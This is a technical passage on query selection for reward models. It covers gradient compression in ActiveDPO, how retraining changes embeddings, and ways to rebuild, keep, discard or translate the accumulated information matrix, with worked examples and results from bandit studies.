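The compression has two stages. The first replaces the full gradient with the gradient of a low-rank adapter, which adds a product BA of two thin matrices to a weight matrix W. Lin and colleagues chose a rank of 128, at which they say adapter gradients are 1–2% of the model's size. The second stage randomly projects the adapter gradient to 8,192 numbers. *LESS* (2024), a method for selecting instruction-tuning data, used a very similar recipe. The random matrix in *LESS* contains only +1 and −1, according to *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026).

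Lin and colleagues rescale gradients to remove the effect of response length, but they contradict themselves about that effect. They first say that raw gradients favour short responses, but when they test the rescaling, they say that raw gradients favour long ones. Either can happen, because an average over tokens tends to shrink as responses get longer, while a sum tends to grow. DPO sums log-probabilities over tokens, so a bias toward long responses seems more likely.

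Rescaling can also hide a real difference. Suppose the gradients of two responses point the same way, with lengths 1 and 3. The gradient of their reward gap has length 2, but rescaling each response's gradient to length 1 before subtracting gives zero.

### Proposition 1 and its assumptions

The theoretical support for ActiveDPO is its Proposition 1, which bounds the error in a predicted reward gap by νσ + ε. It has the same form as the theorem for neural dueling bandits, but σ now uses gradients at the current weights. The proposition assumes that

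- the reward is a fully connected network with a width above some polynomial in the number of rounds and other constants
- labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, and true rewards lie between −1 and 1
- the kernel matrix has no zero eigenvalue
- the network's input is a vector of length 1 that represents the prompt and response together, with two halves that match in absolute value
- training penalises distance from the starting weights.

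The proof first applies the earlier theorem to the combined prompt and response, which gives a bound with the initial gradients. It then shows that switching to current gradients changes σ by a limited amount, and adds this amount to ε. With the width, depth and number of labels from the earlier example and all constants set to 1, the amount added is about 160,000.

Language models are transformers, which do not fit the first assumption. Lin and colleagues say that the argument needs a wide network's kernel to stay constant and its trained predictor to approach the Gaussian process with that kernel. Earlier work established that the kernel stays constant for transformers. There is no general proof that the predictor approaches the Gaussian process, which they acknowledge is the main gap in their analysis.

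One technical condition, that the network's output is zero before training, does suit DPO. The proposition meets it with the matching halves, but the log ratio in DPO's reward starts at zero for every response anyway, because the policy and the reference policy are then identical. However, the experiments use compressed and rescaled gradients, which differ from those in the proposition, so even a proof for transformers would not cover the algorithm as run. Proposition 1 is best read as a motivation for the selection rule.

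### Storage and computation

The Llama 2 model used in the ActiveDPO experiments has 7 billion weights and 4,096 features in its last layer. The table compares the storage needed for one round's 3,000 responses at two bytes per number.

| Features | Numbers per response | Storage for 3,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Full gradient | 7 billion | 42 terabytes |
| Adapter gradient | 70–140 million | 420–840 gigabytes |
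| Projected adapter gradient | 8,192 | 49 megabytes |
| Last layer | 4,096 | 25 megabytes |

After projection, the gradient design needs only twice the storage of the last-layer design. The matrix V is also manageable, at 268 megabytes with four bytes per number, compared with 67 megabytes for the last layer.

Without projection, V would be impossible to store, but the calculation does not need it. For n labelled pairs and a ridge λ,

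GᵀV⁻¹G = (1/λ)[GᵀG − kᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹k],

where K is the n × n matrix of inner products between the labelled pairs' gradients, and k holds their inner products with G. With 1,000 labels, K has only a million entries. The real obstacle is storing or recomputing the gradients, and projection removes it.

Computation differs more. For a prompt and response totalling 500 tokens, a last-layer vector requires only a forward pass, which takes about 3.5 trillion multiplications. An adapter gradient also requires a backward pass through the frozen weights, which takes about as many again. Projecting a gradient with 100 million entries adds 0.8 trillion. The total is about 7.8 trillion, or 2.2 times as many as for the last-layer vector. Lin and colleagues likewise find that the forward and backward passes take most of the time. They argue that human labels usually cost far more than this computation.

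That argument is reasonable for a model whose backbone is being trained anyway. Gradients compare much less favourably if a team freezes the backbone and stores its embeddings, as Shen and colleagues did, because a last-layer design then needs only a pass through a small network in each round. Such a team could still use the gradient of the small network, which has about 270,000 entries in the earlier example, without running the language model again.

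### What the extra features buy

Gradient features can reveal differences that the labels have not covered, as in the tone example, but not whether people care about those differences. Because the network has far more weights than there are labels, the ridge term determines most of the uncertainty, so a gradient design may use many labels on differences that don't affect preference.

The ridge also makes the ranking depend on how the network's weights are scaled. Doubling the weights into a ReLU unit and halving its head weight changes no score, but it doubles the unit's entry in the head's part of the gradient and halves its entries in the body's part. If both parts had length 1 before the change, the squared length of the gradient rises from 2 to 4.25, and the prior variance of the score rises in proportion. A last-layer D-optimal design with enough labels can avoid this problem by dropping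 the ridge, but a whole-network design cannot.

Gradient features also drift during training. In the analysis by Verma and colleagues, the bound on a gradient's change relative to its length falls roughly in inverse proportion to the sixth root of the network's width, so halving the bound takes a network about 64 times as wide. Adapters add another source of drift. Training usually starts with B = 0, which makes the gradient with respect to A zero for every response. Once B changes, those entries become nonzero, and pairs with similar gradients in the first round may have different ones in the second.

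Keeping the gradients fixed could make the model worse. Zhou and colleagues also tested a version of NeuralUCB that used the initial gradients as fixed features, and it did worse than the version that trained the network. If the gradients change, the developers have to recompute them for earlier comparisons too. With 1,000 labelled pairs, that takes up to 2,000 forward and backward passes per round, on top of the 3,000 for new candidates.

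## How embeddings change when the reward model is retrained

The score φᵀβ depends on both the features φ and the head β, so training on each new label changes both unless the developers freeze the body. Some large changes in φ have no effect on a last-layer design, but even a small change can make the old information matrix wrong.

### The effect of one label

Suppose an annotator prefers a response with features φ₁ to one with features φ₂, and the model had given this outcome probability p = σ((φ₁ − φ₂)ᵀβ). The loss on the label is L = −log p, and its derivatives with respect to the features are

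∂L/∂φ₁ = −(1 − p)β and ∂L/∂φ₂ = (1 − p)β.

If the features could move freely, a gradient descent step of size η would move the winner's features by η(1 − p)β and the loser's by −η(1 − p)β. Their difference z would change by 2η(1 − p)β, which points along the current reward direction. With β = (2, 0) and z = (0.2, 1), the model's predicted probability that the winner is preferred is 60%. A step of size 0.5 changes z to about (1, 1), which raises the probability to 88%. The second feature does not change because it has no weight in the head. If the model had ranked the pair wrongly, a step would first bring the two responses closer together along β.

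When a pair has a single label, the loss −log p keeps falling as the reward gap between the two responses grows. If many annotators judged the same pair and 70% of them chose the first response, the loss would be lowest at p = 0.7. Most preference datasets have one label per pair, so only the length of training, any penalty on the weights and the labels on other pairs limit the gap. Some of the change in the embeddings therefore fits noise in the annotators' choices.

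### How the change spreads to other pairs

Retraining cannot change each response's features independently, because all responses pass through the same body weights. *When Distance Distracts* (2025) splits the size of the Bradley–Terry gradient into a prediction error and a term closely related to the distance between the two responses' features. If the features are close, the two responses' contributions to the gradient on the shared weights nearly cancel, so the pair has little effect even when the model ranks it wrongly. A D-optimal rule favours pairs with large feature differences, so it tends to select pairs that also change the body weights a lot.

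The spread is easiest to follow in a linear body, φ = Bu, where u is a frozen embedding and B is a matrix of trainable weights. Let a be the winner's embedding minus the loser's. One gradient step adds η(1 − p)βaᵀ to B. For another pair, with embedding difference a′, the feature difference changes by

η(1 − p)(aᵀa′)β.

The label therefore also moves the other pair along β, in proportion to the overlap between a and a′. If these two differences are orthogonal, the other pair does not move. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) derived the corresponding result for squared error on single examples. They showed that training changes the features only along directions that the training inputs span. With comparisons, the embedding differences span these directions.

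In a deeper network, let J(x) be the matrix of derivatives of φ with respect to the body weights at input x. To first order, the step moves the features of any response x′ by

η(1 − p) J(x′)[J(x₁) − J(x₂)]ᵀβ,

where x₁ and x₂ are the winner and the loser. The product of the two J matrices is generally not a multiple of the identity, so the features of x′ can also move in directions other than β.

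The queries chosen in one round affect the features used to choose the next. Retraining on the new labels changes a linear body by a sum of terms βaᵀ, one for each queried pair at each training step. This changes the features of pairs that resemble the queried ones, but not of pairs unlike all of them.

### Drift that leaves the design unchanged

Suppose retraining replaces every φ with Aφ, where A is one invertible matrix. The head A⁻ᵀβ (A⁻ᵀ is the inverse of Aᵀ) then gives every response its old score, so every p stays the same. The information matrix and the prediction variance become

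M′ = Σ p(1 − p)(Az)(Az)ᵀ = AMAᵀ, so det M′ = (det A)² det M,

(Az)ᵀ(AMAᵀ)⁻¹(Az) = zᵀM⁻¹z.

Every design's determinant changes by the same factor, so the ranking of designs stays the same. The variances of predicted reward gaps and the leverages don't change. Developers could therefore use the old features to select the next batch and get the same batch as with the new ones.

A ridge term breaks this result, because

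det(AMAᵀ + λI) = (det A)² det(M + λ(AᵀA)⁻¹).

The drift has in effect replaced the penalty λI with λ(AᵀA)⁻¹. The two are equal only if A is orthogonal (a rotation, a reflection or both), so that AᵀA = I. For example, suppose λ = 1, there are no earlier labels, and two candidates at even odds have z = (1, 0) and z = (0, 1.2). A ridge design selects the second because it is longer. If retraining doubles the first feature and halves its weight in the head, no score changes, but the first candidate becomes (2, 0) and the design selects it instead. With 4,096 features and 1,000 labels, a design needs a ridge term, so only orthogonal maps are sure to leave its selections unchanged.

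*Neural Linear Bandits* (Zahavy and Mannor, 2019) uses the same invariance to carry uncertainty from one version of a network to the next. The stored variances transfer exactly if the old and new features are both invertible linear maps of the same raw input, though the paper acknowledges that these conditions may be too strong. It also presents this linearity as a consequence of realizability, which is incorrect. For example, if the true reward is an attribute u₁, the features (u₁, u₂) and (u₁, u₂³) can both express it exactly, but no matrix turns one set into the other. An old design can therefore fail even if the reward is exactly linear in the features both before and after retraining.

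### Drift that no linear map reproduces

If the body is linear, with features φ = Bu and as many features as inputs, and B stays invertible, then the features after retraining are B′u = B′B⁻¹φ, a linear function of the old ones. Harmful drift therefore requires a nonlinear layer or a layer with fewer outputs than inputs, and most reward models have both.

In the earlier tone example, the only feature is φ = ω₁u₁ + ω₂u₂, where u₁ is accuracy, u₂ is warmth of tone, ω = (1, 0) and β = 1. Suppose the batch includes a randomly chosen comparison about tone, and the annotator prefers the response that is warmer by 1. The pair has z = 0 and p = 0.5. The derivative for the head is −(1 − p)z = 0, so β does not change and only the body's weights ω do. A gradient step of size 1 gives ω = (1, 0.5).

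In each of two example pairs, the first response is more accurate by 1. It is also warmer by 1 in the first pair and cooler by 1 in the second. Before the step, both pairs have z = 1 and each contributes 0.20 to the information matrix. After the step, the first pair has z = 1.5 and contributes 0.34, while the second has z = 0.5 and contributes 0.06. No function of the old z could produce these different values, because the old z was the same for both pairs.

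For a linear body, training adds cβ(aᵀu) to the features, for some number c. This term is a function of the old features only if a lies in the row space of B, meaning that the old features already measured that contrast between responses. Drift disrupts the design when training on labels makes the body encode a contrast it did not encode before, and such labels are often the most useful for the reward model. After such drift, the accumulated information matrix needs to be corrected, even though the model has improved.

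Drift can also remove a direction from the embeddings. If a weight penalty shrinks an unused feature to zero, A is singular, and information about that feature has no counterpart in the new information matrix.

### What each kind of retraining can change

| Retraining | What can change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Head only | β and every p | Every φ and z |
| Small network on frozen embeddings | φ, as a function of the embedding | The embeddings |
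| Low-rank adapters | Hidden states from the first adapted layer up | The original weights |
| Full fine-tuning | Hidden states at every layer | The text |

Refitting only the head removes drift completely. The information matrix still changes as p̂ changes, but that requires no new features.

A small network can rearrange the embedding nonlinearly. If the developers restart training from new random weights each round, each hidden unit will compute a different feature each time. Reordering the units is an orthogonal map, so it is harmless even with a ridge term. But two training runs usually differ by more than the order of their units, especially when labels are scarce.

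A rank-32 adapter can change the output of one weight matrix in at most 32 directions. The last-layer features can still change in more than 32 directions, because the change passes through nonlinear layers and other adapters first.

### How to measure drift

A useful measure of the change compares the old and new feature differences z on pairs outside the training set, without subtracting their average. The average has no meaning because the order of the responses in a pair is arbitrary, and swapping them changes the sign of z.

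The most direct measure of change is a regression of the new embedding differences on the old. One fits the matrix A that minimises Σ|z′ − Az|², where z and z′ are the old and new differences for a pair, and then computes Σ|z′ − Az|²/Σ|z′|² on pairs not used in the fit. A value near 0 means the new features are almost a linear function of the old. The reverse regression, of old on new, is also needed because the forward regression would fit perfectly if retraining had only deleted a feature. Rescaling the differences to equal variance in every direction keeps a few high-variance directions from dominating the result.

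Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the weighted sum of old features and the weighted sum of new features that correlate most strongly, then repeats this for further sums uncorrelated with the earlier ones. Applying an invertible linear map to either set leaves the correlations unchanged. If both sets have full rank, all d correlations equal 1 exactly when such a map connects them. CCA therefore suits a determinant without a ridge term, but it needs a lot of data. With n pairs and d features, where n is at least d, at least 2d − n of the correlations equal 1 whatever the features are. With 4,096 features, a meaningful result requires more than 8,000 pairs, unless one reduces the dimension first.

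Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the matrices K and K′ of inner products between examples before and after retraining, using tr(KK′)/√(tr(K²)tr(K′²)). (The usual version subtracts the mean embedding first.) CKA stays at 1 if retraining only applies an orthogonal map or rescales all features equally, but stretching one feature lowers it. Its invariances are therefore closer to those of a design with a ridge term, and a low CKA does not establish that drift would change a design without one.

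The rank correlation between old and new leverages over the candidate pool is more relevant to choosing queries. If one uses the same p for both sets of leverages, only changes in the features can lower the correlation. But it gives equal weight to all candidates, including thousands that neither version would select. Design efficiency avoids this problem. One selects a batch with the old features and another with the new, then uses the new features to compute the efficiency of the first batch relative to the second.

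Cosine similarity between a response's old and new features can overstate or understate how much retraining affects the design. If retraining rotates all features by 90°, the cosine is 0 but every design is unchanged. Understating the effect is more likely in practice, because raw features are often nearly parallel. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Puri and Prakash, 2026) reports that in a Llama-based reward model, the average feature vector for harmful responses was 98.6% as long as a typical individual vector, which is possible only if the vectors point in almost the same direction. Suppose each response's features consist of a shared part of length 100 and an individual part of length 10, and retraining replaces the individual part with an unrelated, perpendicular one. The cosine between old and new features is still 0.99, but the shared part cancels in z, so nothing of the old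 feature differences remains.

Distances between averages have a related problem. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) measures drift in two language models by how far the average hidden state moves. A shift common to all responses would increase this distance but cancel in every z.

### Evidence from earlier networks

Nabati and colleagues tested whether the tangent kernel stays constant in networks of ordinary size. They trained networks with 50, 100, 500 and 1,024 units to predict rewards from nine measurements of a space shuttle flight, and computed the kernel for two fixed inputs every 50 training steps. The kernel changed less in wider networks, but at every width it kept changing for a significant part of training. Their smallest networks are close in size to the 64-unit reward networks of Shen and colleagues. The test does not distinguish harmful drift from harmless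 drift, because merely stretching a feature also changes the kernel.

Kumar and colleagues measured how far an image classifier's features moved during fine-tuning. On a dataset of animal photographs, the average distance was 0.0188 for images like those in training and 0.0167 for images of other subtypes, such as brown bears when the training set had only black bears and sloth bears. Their linear theory predicts no movement outside the span of the training data, yet features of the unfamiliar images moved 89% as far. This does not refute the theory, because photographs of different bears have much in common, but it suggests that labels on one kind of response will move a reward model's features for most others. The measured distance also includes rotations of the features, which the theory ignores when comparing feature extractors.

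Accuracy gives better evidence that the drift was not linear. Fine-tuning averaged 85.1% on familiar data, compared with 82.9% for a linear classifier on the frozen features. If fine-tuning had only applied an invertible linear map, a linear classifier on the old features could have made the same predictions. On unfamiliar data, fine-tuning reached 59.3%, compared with 66.2% for the frozen features. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to distortion, in which the head adapts to features that have moved and then performs poorly on inputs whose features have moved less.

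Fitting the head before training the body cut the movement of the embeddings about twentyfold. This agrees with the gradient formula, because a random head produces large errors and pushes features along a random β. Starting each labelling round from the previous head should reduce movement for the same reason.

### Evidence from reward models

In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained low-rank adapters on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using preference labels from a smaller reward model. They compared each layer with the original by CKA and CCA and found the most drift in the middle and final layers. They also penalized the squared distance between the trained and original hidden states. After training on HelpSteer3, a collection of human preferences, accuracy on new pairs from that collection was 75.7% without the penalty, 77.6% with a weak one and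 76.6% with one a hundred times stronger. On a different collection of helpfulness comparisons, accuracy was 54.4%, 61.2% and 58.2% respectively. On both collections, the model was most accurate when drift was limited but not strongly suppressed.

Their test with linear probes gives more information about the kind of drift. They froze the features of the trained models and fitted a new linear head to each on correct labels. The features from penalised training gave 4.1 points higher accuracy on HelpSteer3 and 4.9 points on the other collection. If both models' features had been invertible linear maps of the original ones, the best linear head would have done equally well on each. At least one model had therefore drifted nonlinearly, unless the difference came from how the probes were fitted.

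Puri and Prakash measured last-layer features before and after fine-tuning two public reward models on only 1,000 comparisons. They mainly studied whether teaching a reward model to prefer harmful advice in one field affects other fields, but they also trained a benign control, in which both responses in each pair gave sound medical advice and the label favoured the politer one. They tested on 799 other pairs, each with one sound and one harmful response.

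Politeness training reduced the angle between the features of sound and harmful responses from 27.6° to 4.0° in the Llama-based model and from 31.3° to 8.0° in the Qwen-based one. Full fine-tuning of the Llama-based model gave about 3.5°, so restricting training to rank-32 adapters hardly limited the drift. The angle between hidden states averaged over all response tokens fell less, from 28.8° to 23.9°, but the head does not use that average. In the Llama-based model, the feature vectors kept a length of about 146, so the angle did not shrink merely because a shared component grew. The typical difference z between the two responses' features must have shrunk, from about 70 to 10.

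Meanwhile the head turned by less than 0.5°, so almost all the learning happened in the layers that the neural-linear approximation treats as known. The training settings partly explain why the head moved so little. The optimiser, a version of Adam, moves each weight by at most roughly the learning rate per step. With 4,096 weights, a peak learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and 63 steps, the head could turn by only about 1.2°. The same limit applies to each weight in the body, but the adapters contain tens of millions of them, and their effects add up. Puri and Prakash acknowledge that the head's stability may depend on the learning rate and the single pass through the data.

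They call the compression an artefact of narrow fine-tuning, but much of it may come from a penalty in their loss that keeps rewards centred on zero. This penalty is usually the squared sum of the two scores times a coefficient, here 0.01. The original Llama-based model gave the sound test responses an average score of about 30. If the control's training responses scored similarly, the penalty would have started at 36, while the Bradley–Terry loss on a pair with equal scores is 0.69. Training would then have pushed sound responses down toward zero, where the harmful ones already were. DPO on the harmful training data instead widened the angle between sound and harmful responses, from 19° to at least 51° in the Llama policy. This fits the explanation because DPO lacks the penalty, though DPO also differs in computing its reward from every token.

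In the models trained on harmful preferences, ten steps (160 comparisons) were enough to bring the angles that sound and harmful responses make with the head 60–70% closer together. Shen and colleagues' experiments used batches of 125 to 1,000 comparisons.

These measurements do not establish whether the drift was linear. The typical z shrank by a factor of 7 and the average reward gap by a factor of 12, from 37 to 3, so the drift was not a uniform rescaling. The test pairs also cover few directions. They all contrast sound with harmful advice, and the reported lengths imply that at least three-quarters of the squared length of z lay along one direction common to all pairs.

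The smaller gaps alone would change which pairs a design selects. At a gap of 37, p(1 − p) is about 10⁻¹⁶, so a design based on the original model would never select a pair with one sound and one harmful response. At a gap of 3, p(1 − p) is about 0.05, and such pairs look worth labelling. The original model was probably closer to the truth, since people would nearly always choose the sound advice. Recomputing features and probabilities after every round keeps them consistent with the current model, but it can introduce errors that the earlier model did not have.

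## Updating past information after the features change

A design that accounts for earlier labels needs their information matrix M, but the developers computed M from the features the model had at the time. After retraining, the first coordinate of z, for example, may measure something different. A selection rule will still run with the old M and return plausible variances, so the mistake of using it is easy to miss.

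Suppose there are two features and the labels so far give M = diag(100, 1), so the first weight has variance 0.01 and the second has variance 1. If retraining then swaps the two features and their weights in the head, every score stays the same. A pair whose feature difference is now (1, 0) had a difference of (0, 1) before, so the variance of its predicted score gap should still be 1, but the old matrix gives 0.01.

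A D-optimal rule that used the old matrix would collect labels for the wrong weight. At even odds each label adds 0.25, so the rule would choose (0, 1) over (1, 0) for the next 396 labels, until the second entry had grown from 1 to 100. The correct matrix after the swap is diag(1, 100), and those labels would raise it to diag(1, 199). The same number of labels on (1, 0) would have given diag(100, 100). Relative to that alternative, the rule's design has an efficiency of √(199/10,000), or 14%.

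Combining an old matrix with new features causes harm, although the swap itself is harmless because it is an orthogonal map. Developers can avoid this harm by rebuilding the matrix, discarding it, or translating it into the new features. They can also keep the old matrix and hope that the features have changed very little.

### Rebuilding the matrix

Riquelme and colleagues rebuilt the matrix in their NeuralLinear algorithm after each network update by running all the training data through the network again and giving the new features to the Bayesian regression. For a reward model, rebuilding the matrix requires the text of every labelled pair, or its stored embeddings if the backbone is frozen. The developers then recompute z and p̂ for each pair with the new model, sum p̂(1 − p̂)zzᵀ over all pairs, and add any ridge term.

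In the example this gives diag(1, 100), the correct matrix. The method also copes with nonlinear drift, because it never uses the old features.

Rebuilding the past information from 10,000 labelled pairs takes 20,000 forward passes if retraining changed the backbone. With 7 billion weights and 500 tokens per prompt and response, that is about 7 × 10¹⁶ multiplications, or roughly eight minutes on a processor that sustains 300 trillion operations per second. One epoch of full fine-tuning on the same pairs takes about three times as much computation, so rebuilding adds at most a third to the computation needed for retraining. If only a small network on stored embeddings changed, each pass involves about 270,000 weights, and all 20,000 passes take less than a second.

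Storing the matrix is not a serious obstacle either, since it takes about 67 megabytes in single precision at d = 4,096 and 16 kilobytes with 64 features.

The new features limit how good a rebuilt matrix can be. If retraining has mapped two kinds of response to nearly the same vector, the matrix cannot represent the information earlier labels gave about how they differ.

### Keeping the old matrix

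The method that needs the least computation keeps the existing M and adds a term for each new label, using the features at that time. At d = 4,096, this takes about 17 million multiplications per label and no extra forward passes. If the developers refit only the head, M remains correct except for outdated values of p̂. If they retrain the body, the method produces the error in the example.

Oh, Park and Paik (2025), in *Neural Variance-aware Dueling Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration*, keep the old matrix in a bandit algorithm that learns from comparisons. Each pair's feature difference stays as it was in the round when the algorithm chose the pair, even though the network in their experiments retrains every round. (Their matrix also divides each term by the estimated variance p̂(1 − p̂), whereas the information matrix multiplies by it.)

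They justify this by arguing that training barely changes the features of a sufficiently wide network. The proof requires the width to grow as the sixth power of the number of labels, which means 10¹⁸ units for 1,000 labels, ignoring constants. For narrower networks, the regret bound contains an error term proportional to Td³/m^(1/6), where T is the number of rounds, d the number of features and m the width. One of their experiments used 5 features, 500 units and 10,000 rounds. With all constants set to 1, the error term is about 440,000, but the theory's limits on reward already keep the regret below 20,000.

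The algorithm did much better in practice than this bound suggests. On three artificial reward functions, it had lower regret than the method of Verma and colleagues, which recomputes every gradient. Stale features were evidently tolerable in those tasks, but the two algorithms differ in too many ways for the comparison to show that stale features are harmless.

A compromise is to keep the old matrix and gradually forget it. Multiplying M by 0.9 in the example gives diag(90, 0.9), which still ranks the two directions in the wrong order. *PEARL* (2026) forgets more selectively. It addresses changing user preferences rather than changing features, but the difficulty is similar, because an accumulated matrix "cannot distinguish stale confidence from valid". When a prediction error exceeds the user's running average, the method adds uncertainty back along the feature direction of the error. In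 a test with 1,500 users and responses from 21 language models, it beat NeuralUCB by 2.5 points when preferences drifted moderately.

Selective forgetting would help a query design less, because it relies on errors in the directions where the matrix is overconfident, and a D-optimal rule avoids querying those directions. In the example, the rule would not query (1, 0) during the first 396 labels, so there would be no errors in that direction to use.

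### Discarding the old matrix

Resetting M to a ridge term λI after each retraining requires no old data and no computation. Plain D-opt is equivalent to this, since it scores every batch as if there were no earlier labels.

In the example, a reset rule would divide the 396 labels evenly between the two directions. The correct matrix would become diag(50.5, 149.5), with an efficiency of 87%, compared with 14% for the rule that kept the old matrix. Discarding the old information is therefore much better than keeping it in the wrong coordinates, at least when the features change this drastically. But resetting still wastes half the labels on a weight that earlier labels had already measured well.

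A reset affects only the choice of new pairs, because the labels remain in the training set and the reward model still learns from them. Deleting the labelled examples does more damage. Riquelme and colleagues tried training on a limited buffer of data and stopped after seeing evidence of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it had learned from examples it is no longer trained on.

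### Likelihood matching

Zahavy and Mannor devised likelihood matching for programs that cannot store their whole history. Such a program keeps a small buffer of examples and relies on M for information about the rest. After retraining, it looks for a new matrix that gives the buffered examples the same variances under the new features as M gave them under the old ones.

Their algorithm uses single inputs and a separate matrix for each action. A version for comparisons would use one matrix and feature differences. Let zⱼ and z′ⱼ be the old and new feature differences of stored pair j, and let Q be the unknown inverse of the new matrix. The old variance is

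sⱼ² = zⱼᵀM⁻¹zⱼ,

and the new one should equal it:

z′ⱼᵀQz′ⱼ = sⱼ².

The left side equals tr(Qz′ⱼz′ⱼᵀ), which is linear in the entries of Q. Finding Q is therefore a least-squares problem with one constraint:

minimise Σ [tr(Qz′ⱼz′ⱼᵀ) − sⱼ²]² subject to Q ⪰ 0.

The constraint means that vᵀQv is nonnegative for every vector v. Without it, Q could fit every stored pair and still give some other pair a negative variance. Optimisation problems of this kind are called semidefinite programs.

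In the swap example, suppose the buffer holds three pairs whose old differences were (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Their old variances are 0.01, 1 and 1.01, and their new differences are (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). The first two equations set the diagonal of Q to 1 and 0.01, and the third sets the off-diagonal entry to 0. The new matrix is then correctly diag(1, 100). Without the third pair, the semidefinite constraint would only limit the off-diagonal entry to between −0.1 and 0.1.

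The first version of the algorithm solved the semidefinite program with standard software, which took 10 to 30 seconds on a laptop for 50 features. Nabati and colleagues replaced this with gradient descent. For each stored example in a training batch, their method takes the step

Q ← Q − 2α(z′ᵀQz′ − s²)z′z′ᵀ,

where α is the step size. It then computes the eigenvalues of Q and raises any negative ones to restore the constraint. In the swap example, starting from the old inverse diag(0.01, 1) with α = 0.5, one step on each of the first two pairs gives diag(1, 0.01). Nabati and colleagues use the same batch to train the network and to update Q, so the features change by only one training step between corrections. The head's current weights serve as the mean of the new prior.

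The published pseudocode appears to count some information twice. It adds the buffered examples to the old matrix before matching and again afterwards. A query design should include them only once, or the matrix will imply too much certainty.

Matching also has more unknowns than equations. With 50 features, Q has 1,275 separate entries, while the buffer of Nabati and colleagues provides 100 equations per action. The old inverse serves as the starting guess and determines everything the equations leave open. This is reasonable if the features change slightly at each step, but not if the developers retrain for several epochs at once. At d = 4,096, Q has about 8.4 million separate entries, and finding the eigenvalues takes hundreds of billions of operations per step.

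Nonlinear drift creates a worse problem. In the earlier example of accuracy and tone, two equally accurate responses with different tones had z = 0, so the old variance of their reward gap was 0. One label about tone changed their feature difference to 0.5. Matching the old variance would then require 0.25Q = 0, so Q would be 0 and the model would be certain about every reward gap. Matching would thus transfer the old model's false certainty to a feature that has just begun to measure tone. Nabati and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the reward is approximately linear in every representation the network learns.

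### Results in bandit tasks

Nabati and colleagues compared these methods on 11 datasets over 5,000 steps, using networks whose last hidden layer had 50 units. They scaled the rewards so that 0 corresponds to random choice and 1 to the best algorithm on each dataset.

| Method | Matrix after the network changes | Average reward | Median reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full memory | Rebuilt from every example | 0.914 | 0.970 |
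| Likelihood matching | Translated, plus the buffer | 0.917 | 1.000 |
| Old sums kept | Left in the old coordinates | 0.832 | 0.941 |
| No correction | Rebuilt from the buffer alone | 0.588 | 0.686 |
| Mean matching | Rebuilt from the buffer, with the head's weights as prior mean | 0.572 | 0.679 |

Matching therefore recovered most of what the limited buffer had lost. Its tiny lead over full memory means little, because the full-memory version retrained only every 400 steps while the others trained at every step. Results varied a good deal between datasets. On an epilepsy dataset, full memory scored 1.000 and matching scored 0.684, but on census data matching scored 1.000 and full memory scored 0.860.

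One dataset, Scania Trucks, also accounts for about half of the average gap between matching and the old sums. Matching scored 0.745 there and the old sums 0.259, but a random policy earned 4,663 and the best algorithm 4,922, so scaling makes small differences in reward look large. Without that dataset, the averages are 0.93 for matching and 0.89 for the old sums.

Keeping the old sums worked much better than making no correction, the opposite of the result in the swap example. There are two likely reasons. First, the features in these tasks changed gradually, so the old matrix remained roughly right. Second, the uncorrected algorithm kept returning to a matrix based on at most 100 examples per action, so it kept trying actions that earlier data had already shown to be poor. A bandit algorithm loses reward each time it tries a poor action, while a query design loses only some of the value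 of a label.

How well matching works also depends on how it is implemented. In Zahavy and Mannor's earlier tests, it did worse than no correction on two of ten datasets, Jester and Smartphones, but in the later tests it did far better on both. Duran-Martin, Kara and Murphy (2021), in *Efficient Online Bayesian Inference for Neural Bandits*, ran the published code on three of the datasets. Matching was among the best methods on the space shuttle data, but it was very slow. Differences between most methods were often within the error bars, and Duran-Martin and colleagues concluded that the benchmark is too simple to separate such algorithms reliably.

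Duran-Martin and colleagues propose tracking uncertainty in the weights of the whole network instead. To reduce computation, they restrict the weights to a few hundred directions, found during a warm-up period, and update a normal distribution over positions in that space. The directions then stay fixed, so retraining cannot swap the coordinates. The gradients can still become outdated, because the method linearises the network when each example arrives and does not revisit that example later. On handwritten digits, the method outperformed a neural-linear method with unlimited memory. The largest networks had about a million weights, and the rewards were numerical, although they expect the method to extend to yes-or-no outcomes.

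The main argument against likelihood matching for reward models is that it is rarely necessary. Preference datasets are usually small enough to re-embed, unlike the data from a bandit program, which may run indefinitely. Re-embedding even the 273,000 comparisons in the largest training set of the *RewardUQ* benchmark would take about three and a half hours on the processor assumed above. Matching makes more sense if the developers had to delete old texts, for instance to protect users' privacy.

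### How often to retrain

Developers can also change the features less often. Riquelme and colleagues updated the linear regression after every observation but trained the network only every 20 steps. Developers can do the same with a reward model by refitting the head after each small batch of labels and training the body occasionally. While the body is fixed, updating M requires recomputing p̂ but not the features.

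*Bayesian Optimization via Continual Variational Last Layer Training* (Brunzema, Jordahn et al., 2024) compared schedules for retraining the whole network. Retraining at fixed intervals worked poorly. Retraining often at first and less often later worked substantially better, which makes sense because early features are learned from very little data. The paper's main method retrains the network when the model assigns a new observation too low a probability, and otherwise updates only the last layer.

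A single upset is weak evidence for retraining, since a response with a 90% chance of winning should lose one time in ten. Over 100 such pairs, the average loss −log p should be about 0.33, and it rises to 0.65 if the favoured response wins only 75 times. But at p̂ = 0.5 the loss is 0.69 whichever response wins, so pairs with predicted even odds, which a D-optimal rule often selects, cannot trigger retraining however wrong the model is about them.

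Brunzema and colleagues also found that starting each retraining from the previous weights had little benefit, and that starting from fresh weights often helped exploration somewhat. With fresh weights, the matrix can still be rebuilt from the new features, but a matrix kept from before the retraining would be almost meaningless.

The most direct evidence for reward models comes from Shen and colleagues, who retrained after every batch and compared batches of 125, 250, 500 and 1,000 labels. They used embeddings from three open models, a helpfulness dataset and a harmlessness dataset, and five random seeds. They measured how well the reward model ranked 500 responses to each test prompt and how good its top-ranked response was. Smaller batches gave better and generally more stable results for D-opt and its past-aware version, while the other methods showed no clear trend.

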